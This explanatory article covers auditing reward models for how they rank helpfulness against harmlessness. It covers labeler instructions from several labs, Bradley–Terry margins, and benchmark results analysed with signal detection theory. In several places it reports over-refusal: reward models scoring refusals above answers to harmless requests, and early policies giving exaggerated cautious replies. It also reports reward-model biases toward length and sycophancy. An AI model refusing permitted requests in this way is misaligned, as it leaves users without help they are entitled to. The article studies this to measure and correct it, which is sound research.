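# Auditing reward models for how they trade helpfulness against harmlessness

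## What is a reward model, and how can it put one value before another?

A reward model is a language model that developers have modified to take a prompt (what the user wrote) and a response, and output a single score instead of text. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the response people would choose gets the higher score. They then use the scores to train an AI assistant.

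Developers generally want the assistant to be helpful, meaning that it does what the user asks, and harmless, meaning that it does not produce abusive text or help anyone hurt others. Often one response is best on both counts. When the most helpful response is not the most harmless, the reward model still ranks one above the other, and the pattern in these rankings amounts to a priority rule, even if nobody wrote it down. Auditing a reward model for this trade-off means recovering that rule from the model's scores or internal activity and checking it against the instructions given to the labelers, the people or AI models standing in for them who choose between responses.

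The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is substantial. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained some reward models mainly on one of the two qualities, and these did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data could favour help where it was appropriate and polite refusal where the request was harmful. So one score can reflect both values, but it then contains some order of priority or rate of exchange between them.

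### From labeled pairs to a trained assistant

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models.

1. Labelers write example responses, and the developers train a language model to imitate them. The result is a model that can produce responses of its own.
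2. The model writes several responses to each prompt, labelers rank them, and the developers train a reward model to predict the rankings. OpenAI's labelers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Nine responses make 36 preference pairs, a preference pair being two responses to one prompt with a label for the one that the labeler chose.
3. The assistant writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point. The assistant that comes out of this step is the policy.

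The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a request for the most effective strategies of car thieves. A labeler might see two responses to it, one that gives tools and steps in working detail and one that declines. The detailed answer is more helpful to the person asking, but the refusal is safer for car owners.

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers labeled helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the two labels disagree: the full answer wins on helpfulness and the refusal wins on harmlessness. An ordinary preference pair gets only one label, so the labeler has to decide which quality matters more. In the data of Bai and colleagues, labelers picked the more helpful response in one set of conversations and the more harmful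 response in another, so the two values were first weighed against each other in the reward model.

### What a score means

Reward models of this kind usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeler chooses response A over response B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

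The difference r(x, A) − r(x, B) is the reward margin. A margin of 0 predicts an even split among labelers, a margin of 2 predicts that 88 percent choose A, and a margin of −1 predicts that 27 percent do. Training minimises the average, over all preference pairs, of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

If the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.13 for a margin of 2 in favour of A and 1.31 for a margin of −1, so training pushes the network toward the larger margin.

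Now add to every score some quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The new margin is

$$\big(r(x,A) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,B) + c(x)\big) = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

The added term cancels for any function c, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a term. Developers use this freedom. In the preprint version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers shift all the scores so that the labelers' own example responses average zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy derived from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

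An auditor therefore cannot tell from refusal scores alone whether a reward model favours refusal more strongly on one prompt than on another. If a refusal scores −3 on the car-theft question and 2 on a question about poisons, c(x) alone could account for the five-point gap. The auditor also has to score an answer to each question and calculate the margin between the refusal and the answer. These margins can be compared across prompts because c(x) cancels out within each one.

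In practice, raw scores do contain some information about which prompts have better responses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to select the top 30 percent of a pool of responses to many different prompts, first by raw score and then after subtracting the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction changes only how responses to different prompts rank against each other, yet it lowered the average human helpfulness rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee that raw scores will contain this information, but an audit does not need it.

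Margins from a reward model trained on the mixed data may also slightly understate how lopsided the labelers' choices were. Bai and colleagues compared predicted with actual choices and found that models trained only for helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on the mixed data were slightly under-confident.

### Three forms of priority rule

A priority rule can be a strict order that compares responses on harm first and uses helpfulness only to break a tie. It can be a weighted trade-off, in which enough extra help makes up for some extra harm. It can also depend on the kind of request, with harm counting for more in some conversations than in others.

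To see how the forms differ, suppose the detailed answer about car theft has a helpfulness of 9 and a harm of 3, while the refusal has a helpfulness of 1 and a harm of 0. Under the weighted exchange, the score is helpfulness minus a weight times harm.

| Priority rule | Detailed answer | Refusal | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order, harm first | harm 3 | harm 0 | Refusal |
| Weighted exchange, weight 2 | 9 − 2×3 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Detailed answer |
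| Depends on request: user runs a car park and wants to protect it, weight 2 | 9 − 2×3 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Detailed answer |
| Depends on request: user announces a theft, weight 6 | 9 − 6×3 = −9 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Refusal |

The two texts never change. Only the rule does, and in the last two rows only the user's situation.

An auditor cannot identify the rule from one ranking. With a weight of 3 on harm, the detailed answer scores 0 and the refusal scores 1, so the weighted exchange puts the refusal first, as the strict order does. To tell the two rules apart, an auditor has to hold the answer's harm at 3 and raise its helpfulness. Once helpfulness passes 10, the weighted rule puts the answer first, while the strict order still puts the refusal first. But if helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and harm comes in whole units, any weight above 10 reproduces the strict order on every possible pair, and no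 test could separate the two. The rule that depends on the request is similarly ambiguous. An announced theft might raise the weight on harm, as in the table, or it might raise the detailed answer's harm from 3 to 9 while the weight stays at 2, and both changes produce the same scores.

Developers have deliberately built all three forms, or something close to them, into training. Dai and colleagues maximise helpfulness subject to a ceiling on harm. This is close to a strict order, except that harm stops counting below the ceiling, where a strict order would still prefer the less harmful response. A ceiling for every response proved hard to enforce, so they limited the average harm instead and turned the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The actual computation is therefore a weighted exchange between helpfulness and harm, and the weight moves during training as the policy's expected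 harm changes.

Yuan and colleagues calculate the reward as h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. When compliance is partial, greater helpfulness can make up for lower safety. For example, a borderline answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45, which is higher than the 0.4 for a fully safe refusal with h = 0.4. A fully safe refusal with h = 0 gets the same reward as a severe violation, which is one reason h also includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative.

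*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a simple example of a rule that depends on the request. Each general query belongs to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and the response gets the reward for that dataset. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta also kept the two values apart by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the trade-off can make it hard for a single model to do well on both.

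In such designs, an auditor can read the formula that combines the scores. A single reward model trained on mixed labels has no such formula, and an audit can reveal the most about this kind of model.

### Rule, labels, ranking and behaviour

"What the model was taught to prefer" can mean any of four things that are easily confused: the written rule, the labels, the reward model's ranking and the policy's behaviour. There can be a mismatch between each of these and the next.

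The labelers' instructions contain a written priority rule, but the labels record the choices labelers actually made, and people working from the same instructions often choose differently. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues found only about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. Disagreement also affects how to interpret a margin. If half the labelers apply a strict order to the car-theft pair and the other half apply the weighted exchange with a weight of 2, the best-fitting margin is 0, even though none of the labelers is indifferent.

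The reward model's ranking is an imperfect fit to the labels. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time. Some of the misfit comes from giving each response a single score. If labelers on the whole prefer a vague overview to a refusal, a detailed answer to a vague overview, and a refusal to a detailed answer, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses were compared. Two teams could therefore collect labels from the same people under the same instructions and get different rankings because they compared different responses.

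Reward models can also misjudge responses by relying on shortcuts. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user for the sake of agreeing). A detailed answer is usually longer than a refusal, so a bias toward length could easily be mistaken for a strong preference for helpfulness.

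An over-cautious assistant is weak evidence of an over-cautious reward model, because the policy's behaviour also depends on how it was trained. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. They think training had overshot on harmlessness and fallen short on helpfulness, because a bare refusal is easy to learn and already scores very well on harmful prompts, while helpfulness takes longer to improve. They partly fixed this by including more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which can change the policy's behaviour without changing any of the reward model's scores.

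The auditor compares the written rule with the reward model's ranking. If the two do not match, the labelers may have departed from their instructions, or the reward model may rank responses differently from the labels. The auditor has to check the labels as well to find out which happened.

Three kinds of model yield a ranking that an auditor can examine. A classifier reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs one number, and Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, simply check which of two responses gets the higher one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the policy then defines an implicit reward,

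$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref is the same for the model before this training, and β is a constant that sets how far the policy may move. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone and cancels from every margin, so the auditor compares how much training raised or lowered the probability of each response. Finally, an AI model can act as a judge and rate each response in words or digits. The ranking may then be coarse: when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten sampled ratings per response from each of two Claude models, 27 and 36 percent of the pairs within a prompt still came out as ties.

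## What were labelers told to put first?

When labelers produced the training data for InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI told them to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. When they judged the finished models, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If an auditor finds that the reward model favours a helpful but harmful answer, that preference is consistent with the instructions for labeling training data but not with those for the final evaluation.

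Anthropic, Meta and a group at Peking University asked labelers about helpfulness and harm separately. The labelers mostly did not have to rank one value above the other. As a result, much of the priority rule came from how the researchers combined the labels.

### OpenAI's two rules for InstructGPT

The only fair standard for InstructGPT's reward model is the rule labelers were given for the training data, which OpenAI described in a single sentence. That sentence calls helpfulness "most important", which could mean that helpfulness strictly comes first or just that it has the most weight. If it just has the most weight, a harmful enough answer could still lose to a less helpful one.

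The conflict probably did not come up often. Of the reward model's training prompts that labelers checked for sensitive content, they marked 6.9 percent as sensitive. The labelers were also unusually alert to harm because OpenAI screened them partly for their ability to identify potentially harmful outputs, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

OpenAI spelled out the evaluation rule at much greater length. For most tasks, the more truthful and harmless output should win over the more helpful one. The exception has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

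1. One output is much more helpful than the other.
2. That output is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task does not seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. One response explains how to use a caustic cleaner and includes a short safety warning, while the other just recommends a plumber. The labeler should prefer the explanation because it is much more helpful and only slightly riskier. If the user asks about changing the dose of a medicine, the same gap in helpfulness is not enough, and the labeler should prefer the more cautious response.

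The exception lets labelers prefer a much more helpful response only when the stakes are low and the response is just slightly more harmful. OpenAI put no numbers on "much" or "slightly", so an auditor cannot check a reward model against an exact threshold. But under this rule, the ranking should change when the helpfulness gap shrinks, when the harm gap grows, or when the task moves into a high-stakes domain. An auditor testing for these changes has to hold truthfulness constant, because the exception treats a small loss of truthfulness the same way as a small increase in harm.

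When two outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, evaluators had to consider which was more likely to harm an "end user". OpenAI defined end users as the people the task would affect most in the real world. For the car-theft question, that could mean the car owners rather than the person typing. If the task did not make the answer clear, evaluators marked a tie. In borderline cases, they were to imagine which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help.

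OpenAI was still exploring how to make truthfulness and harmlessness sometimes take priority in training, particularly by having the model refuse certain instructions. It saw two difficulties. Applications differ in risk, so developers would probably want to configure what a model refuses when they use it, rather than have it fixed in training. A model might also over-generalise and refuse innocuous instructions, a problem now called over-refusal.

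### Anthropic's two collections

Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because they wanted to test their training techniques rather than define the terms. In the helpfulness collection, workers asked the assistant for help and judged honesty as well as helpfulness. In the harmlessness collection, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so a reward model has to be trained to score the other response higher.

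Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes workers as labeling the response "deemed more helpful or harmless", which leaves out the reversal. Because workers kept choosing the more harmful response, conversations moved in a harmful direction, and the data contained little about how a good assistant should handle a harmful request after the first turn. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They called this "hostage negotiation", and the labels did little to distinguish it from a bare refusal. In early versions of the experiment, they had asked workers to pick the least harmful response while trying to provoke harm, but workers sometimes found this confusing and made mistakes.

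The helpfulness instructions also covered harm. Under a page of more detailed guidance, the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse to help with anything highly inappropriate. A worker who followed this guidance would choose the refusal on the car-theft question even when comparing responses for helpfulness. The helpfulness data is therefore not a record of what people prefer when they ignore harm.

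Anthropic also asked its regular workers to try tasks that only looked bad, such as rewriting an angry email full of curse words to make it friendly. Its stated aim was to distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness more precisely. In the same message, Anthropic suggested that workers collecting harmlessness data treat factual errors on important matters as harmful. A reward model trained on these labels may therefore penalize a response as harmful partly because it is factually wrong.

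These instructions come closest to a rule that depends on the request. Help matters most in ordinary conversations, and avoiding harm matters most when someone is trying to cause it. Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may learn something similar, first identifying which collection a conversation resembles and then scoring the response accordingly. No written instruction covers a conversation that could belong to either collection.

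The researchers also influenced the priority through the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness data, which the labelers did not decide. Across all stages of the project, they collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. In one experiment, raising the weight on the training loss for harmlessness data from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest model (13 million parameters), but by only 1.5 percent in the largest (52 billion). The balance between the two kinds of data thus mattered less in the large model.

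### Llama 2's labels and formula

Meta gave its annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful under the first set but were unsafe under the second. In the safety task, annotators wrote a prompt that they thought would provoke an unsafe response, then chose the safest of the responses.

According to *Llama 2*, the chosen response was safe and the other unsafe in 18 percent of the safety data. Both were safe in 47 percent and both unsafe in 35 percent. Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer response. When only one response in a remaining pair is safe, it is therefore always the chosen one, and the data can't show how often annotators chose otherwise.

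Meta combined the scores of its separate safety and helpfulness reward models when it trained the assistant. Write R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The combined score for response y to prompt x is

$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y)<0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta put the safety tag on prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. On those prompts, the helpfulness score has no influence. On other prompts, the helpfulness score determines the combined score unless the safety score is below 0.15. Meta then rescaled the combined scores to make training more stable.

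The switch at 0.15 can rank a less safe response above a safer one. Suppose that, on an untagged prompt, one response has a safety score of 0.14 and another has a safety score of 0.90 but a helpfulness score of 0.10. The formula gives the first response 0.14 and the second 0.10, so the first ranks higher. Meta wanted to prioritise safety, but the formula does not guarantee this outside the tagged prompts.

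The threshold also misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, it caught only 55 percent of them (recall), though 89 percent of the responses it flagged were unsafe (precision). An unsafe response that gets past the threshold on an untagged prompt is scored on its helpfulness.

That score doesn't purely measure helpfulness, because Meta trained the helpfulness model partly on safety data. Meta also mixed 10 percent helpfulness data into the safety model's training data, which was especially useful for ranking pairs in which both responses were safe.

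Annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred a response, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta changed the training loss for these models by subtracting from each reward margin an amount that is larger for stronger preferences, which trains them to score responses further apart when annotators found them very different. A margin of 2 therefore no longer simply means that the model predicts 88 percent of labelers would choose the higher-scoring response.

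Two other Meta instructions are about how to respond to prompts, though they are easy to mistake for rules about comparing responses. Meta told the people who wrote example responses to put harmlessness above informativeness and helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic response. It also gave a general guide for the model, which should respond to risky prompts by dealing with any immediate safety concern, explaining the risks, and then giving additional information if possible. Annotators also worked with these guidelines, but the guidelines don't specify which of two imperfect responses to prefer.

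### Separate labels for help and harm

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset in which every comparison has one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Crowdworkers first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime, and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Workers then saw several responses to the same prompt, with their safety labels, and ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

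Harm did not count in the helpfulness ranking. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, step-by-step answer counts as helpful because it is accurate and thorough, even though what it enables makes it extremely harmful. In the harmlessness ranking, a safe response always had to come above an unsafe one. Workers could flag safety labels they thought were wrong, and the researchers reviewed the comparisons involved.

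Labelers judged the safety of the question and answer together, so a harmful question did not automatically make the pair unsafe. The answer could neutralise the risk, for example by steering the user toward a better course of action. This standard is more lenient than one that treats any engagement with a dangerous topic as harmful.

Dai and colleagues used the same labeling scheme for Safe RLHF. They also tested having workers give one overall preference for the same kind of responses. Workers agreed with one another 61.65 percent of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety when they judged the two separately. In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90 percent of the separate labels but fewer than 80 percent of the overall ones. This suggests workers weighed the two values differently from one another and from the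 researchers. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later study, also found that training on separate labels gave significantly better results than training on a single preference.

Labeling helpfulness and harmlessness separately does not remove disagreement, though. In the larger version of BeaverTails, agreement was 62.39 percent for helpfulness and 60.91 percent for harmlessness, but 81.68 percent on whether a response was safe. The safe-or-unsafe label is therefore a more reliable standard for an audit than the harmlessness ranking.

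The labelers had no instructions for cases where the two rankings conflicted, but their safety labels had some influence on the priority rule. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model, which scores harm, to give unsafe responses scores above zero and safe ones scores below it. They then used zero as the reference point for the ceiling on harm in training. In effect, labelers decided which responses were too harmful, and the researchers decided how strongly training should penalise them.

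### Does a bare refusal count as harmless?

A refusal that says only "I can't answer this question" would normally count as safe under the BeaverTails definition because it does nothing dangerous. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later extension of Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text, instead gives a refusal a harmlessness rating of 0 unless it offers a meaningful next step or tries to reduce the harm. Ratings of 2 or 3 require a detailed explanation with clear reasoning about how to reduce harm or promote safety.

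In these instructions, the harmlessness rating includes part of what other instructions count as helpfulness. A reward model trained on such ratings should prefer a thoughtful refusal to a curt one. An auditor who used only curt refusals could conclude that the model gives too little weight to avoiding harm, when it might have learned the definition of harmlessness used in its labels.

When an AI model replaces a human labeler, its written instructions can be as short as a prompt. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that asks a judge model whether a response is harmful, yes or no. The judge should consider whether the response is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without modesty or care. The prompt does not ask about helpfulness, so a bare refusal and an excellent safe answer should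 both get a "no". When two responses get the same verdict, the labels also don't show whether one is slightly more harmful than the other.

### What the rules predict

The table applies these instructions to three cases. In the first, a user makes a clearly harmful request, and the two responses are a full answer and a polite refusal. In the second, a harmless request contains alarming words, as when someone asks how to kill a computer process, and the two responses are a safe answer and a refusal. In the third, one response is much more helpful than the other but slightly more harmful.

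Each cell gives the response that should rank higher. "Undecided" means the rule as described above does not settle the case. The first row is based on reading "most important" as a strict order. The Llama 2 formula row shows what Meta's scoring was meant to reward, assuming accurate scores, and is not an instruction to labelers.

| Written rule | Clearly harmful request | Harmless request, alarming words | Much more helpful, slightly more harmful |
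|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labels | Full answer | Answer | More helpful response |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Refusal | Answer | More helpful response; less harmful one in a high-stakes domain |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness collection | Refusal, if the request is highly inappropriate | Answer | More helpful response, unless it condones obviously bad behaviour |
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness collection | Refusal | **Undecided** | Less harmful response |
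| *Llama 2*, safety labels | Refusal | **Undecided** | Less harmful response |
| *Llama 2*, combined score | Refusal, if the prompt has a safety tag | Answer without a tag; **undecided** with one | More helpful response without a tag, if its safety score is at least 0.15; less harmful one with a tag |
| Ji and colleagues, helpfulness ranking | Full answer | Answer | More helpful response |
| Ji and colleagues, harmlessness ranking | Refusal | **Undecided** | Less harmful response |
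| Ji and colleagues, both rankings together | **Undecided** | Answer, if both responses are equally harmless | **Undecided** |
| AI judge asked only about harm | Refusal | **Undecided** | **Undecided**, unless only one response counts as harmful |

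## What do tests with requests to refuse and requests to answer show?

An auditor can learn a lot about a reward model's priority rule by checking whether it scores a refusal or an answer higher on two kinds of request. On a should-refuse prompt, such as a question about how to make a bomb, the refusal should score higher. On a should-comply prompt, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game, the answer should score higher. Should-comply prompts are harmless but often contain alarming words. A reward model leans toward caution if it scores the refusal higher on most prompts of both kinds, and toward help if it scores the answer higher on most prompts of both kinds.

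Researchers have found some reward models that strongly favor refusing and others that strongly favor answering. But these preferences are hard to interpret because they can change with the formatting of the responses and the choice of harmful prompts.

### RewardBench and its three groups of models

Lambert and colleagues published their benchmark, RewardBench, in 2024. Its safety section has 740 preference pairs in five subsets.

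| Subset | Pairs | Response that should win |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, dangerous | 100 | Refusal |
| Refusals, offensive | 100 | Refusal |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | Refusal |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Refusal |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | Answer |

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, tests for exaggerated caution and includes both prompts that should be refused and prompts that should be answered. Do-Not-Answer is a collection of questions that assistants should decline. The first two subsets come from a dataset that was still in development at the Allen Institute for AI. A reward model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it ranks the right response first, so random guessing scores about 50.

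Lambert and colleagues sorted reward models into three groups by their scores on these subsets. On the XSTest prompts, Starling-RM-34B was right on 97.4 percent of the should-refuse pairs and 93.6 percent of the should-respond pairs, so it usually scored refusals higher for harmful requests and answers higher for harmless ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was right on 80.5 and 41.6 percent, so it scored the refusal higher for most of the harmless requests. UltraRM-13B was right on 66.2 and 94.8 percent. It nearly always scored the answer higher for harmless requests, but it also did so for about a third of the harmful ones. Lambert and colleagues describe UltraRM as focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

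These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current reward models. They are still useful examples because the benchmark reports scores for the two kinds of prompt separately.

Some of Qwen's apparent preference for refusal could come from the choice of reference model. Its developers trained it with DPO, so its implicit reward depends on a reference model, and they did not clearly document which one they used. When Lambert and colleagues calculated the reward without any reference model, Qwen's safety score fell by 30.6 points. In other tests, DPO models fell to about the level of random guessing when given a similar but wrong reference model.

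### A single safety score favours refusal

RewardBench also combines the five subsets into one safety score. Refusal is the right choice in 490 of the 740 pairs, so a model that always preferred the refusal would get 66 percent of them right, while one that always preferred the answer would get 34 percent. The first model would score almost twice as high, even though neither model's choices depend on the request.

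The mix of prompts can change which model scores higher. StableLM-2-12B-Chat scored 91.6 percent on XSTest's should-refuse pairs and 56.8 percent on its should-respond pairs, while Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward scored 61.0 and 90.4 percent. Weighting all five subsets by size gives StableLM 78 percent and Ziya 64 percent. On the XSTest pairs alone, where most prompts call for an answer, Ziya scores higher, with 79 percent to StableLM's 70 percent.

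The safety averages that Lambert and colleagues print beside the subset scores do not match the averages of those scores weighted by subset size. For Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, they print 76.3, while the weighted average is 71.2. The subset scores are therefore a better basis for an audit than the printed averages.

### Failing to recognise harm, or ranking it low?

If a reward model prefers the detailed answer to the car-theft question, it may treat the answer as harmful but give more weight to its helpfulness, which would show a priority. Or it may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, in which case its choice doesn't show how it ranks harm against helpfulness. This ambiguity is the main objection to inferring a priority rule from benchmark scores.

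Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception, offers a partial answer. It separates how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily the observer says "yes". For a reward model, "yes" means preferring the refusal. Let H be the share of should-refuse prompts on which the model prefers the refusal, and F the share of should-comply prompts on which it does the same. F is therefore 100 percent minus the should-respond score. The two measures are

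$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big),$$

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. The sensitivity d′ is 0 if the model prefers refusals equally often on both kinds of prompt, and it grows as the model separates them better. The leaning c is negative if the model leans toward refusing and positive if it leans toward answering.

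Both measures describe the reward margin, which is the refusal's score minus the answer's score. If the margin is normally distributed with the same spread on both kinds of prompt, d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and c shows how far their midpoint lies from a margin of zero.

For UltraRM, H is 66.2 percent, which gives z = 0.42, and F is 5.2 percent, which gives z = −1.63. So d′ is 0.42 + 1.63, or about 2.04 using the unrounded z values, and c is half of 1.63 − 0.42, or about 0.60. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the XSTest scores and do not appear in the RewardBench paper.

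| Reward model | Should refuse | Should respond | Sensitivity d′ | Leaning c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4 | 93.6 | 3.47 | −0.21 |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2 | 94.8 | 2.04 | +0.60 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5 | 41.6 | 0.65 | −0.54 |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 91.6 | 56.8 | 1.55 | −0.60 |
| Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward | 61.0 | 90.4 | 1.58 | +0.51 |

Qwen's low sensitivity means its choices depend only weakly on whether the request is harmful. Most of its errors on harmless prompts may come from failing to distinguish them from harmful ones, with some additional bias toward refusal.

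StableLM and Ziya are the most informative comparison. They separate harmful from harmless prompts about equally well, but one errs mostly by favouring refusals and the other by favouring answers. A difference in how well they detect harm therefore can't explain their opposite errors.

With this many prompts, the standard error of c is about 0.1, so Starling's slight leaning toward refusal could be chance, but the other four leanings are too large for that. A perfect score gives no finite d′ or c, because z is infinite at 100 percent. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B was right on all 154 of XSTest's should-refuse pairs and on 87.2 percent of the should-respond pairs. Counting half an error, a common correction, gives a d′ of about 3.9 and a c of about −0.8, but both numbers depend heavily on the correction.

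The assumption about normal curves also needs checking. Lambert and colleagues found that few reward models had normally distributed scores across their benchmark. They looked at raw scores, not at the margins between refusals and answers, so the margins could still be close to normal. An auditor can check this with the scores they released for individual responses.

### What sensitivity and leaning leave open

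Sensitivity measures how well the *scores* separate harmful from harmless requests, which depends partly on how much weight the model gives to harm. Suppose a refusal always loses one point for helpfulness, and other features of the responses add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. If harm adds 2 points to the refusal's margin over the answer, that margin averages +1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones. The refusal then wins 98 percent of the time on harmful requests and 2 percent on harmless ones.

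If harm adds only 1.2 points, the average margin on harmful requests falls to +0.2, and the refusal scores higher only 66 percent of the time. Results on harmless requests don't change. Sensitivity drops from 4 to 2.4 even though the model still detects the harm in every request. The resulting scores, 66 percent on harmful requests and 98 percent on harmless ones, are similar to UltraRM's.

A different model could get similar scores by detecting harm in only two-thirds of harmful requests and scoring the refusal much higher in those cases. The two subset scores cannot distinguish these explanations, but the margins on individual prompts might. If the model gives harm too little weight, its margins on harmful prompts should form one group close to zero. If it misses some harms, they should form two groups, one clearly positive and the other similar to its margins on harmless prompts.

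A reward model has no single leaning that holds for all harmful requests, so the choice of harmful prompts also matters. UltraRM preferred the refusal on 66.2 percent of XSTest's harmful prompts, but on only 18 percent of the "dangerous" subset and 21 percent of the "offensive" one. Even Starling, which looked well balanced on XSTest, was right on only 61.8 percent of the Do-Not-Answer pairs. Replacing XSTest's harmful prompts with these pairs changes Starling's leaning from −0.21 to +0.61, about the same as UltraRM's on XSTest. Starling may detect fewer of the harms in Do-Not-Answer, or give them less weight.

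### Style can reverse the apparent priority

A response's layout, as well as its length, can influence its score. To separate style from substance, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses three versions of every response: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown headings, bullet points and bold type. It compares each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one, for nine comparisons per prompt.

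Their safety section has 157 should-respond prompts and 284 should-refuse prompts. They report separate scores for comparisons in which the right response had the more elaborate style, the wrong response did, or the two styles matched. The table regroups these scores to show what happens when the refusal or the answer is more elaborate. Each cell gives the should-refuse score followed by the should-respond score.

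| Reward model | Refusal more elaborate | Same style | Answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 / 89.6 | 98.8 / 93.4 | 97.2 / 96.4 |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 76.9 / 37.2 | 99.1 / 38.2 | 99.7 / 40.1 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena data | 87.1 / 31.4 | 45.5 / 76.9 | 8.3 / 89.6 |

When the refusal is more elaborate, the Tulu model looks over-cautious because it prefers the refusal on most prompts of both kinds. When the answer is more elaborate, the model seems to put helpfulness first almost every time. The leaning c moves from −0.8 to +1.3 on the same requests. An auditor who tested this model only with short refusals and long answers would recover a rule that largely reflects a preference for longer, better-formatted text.

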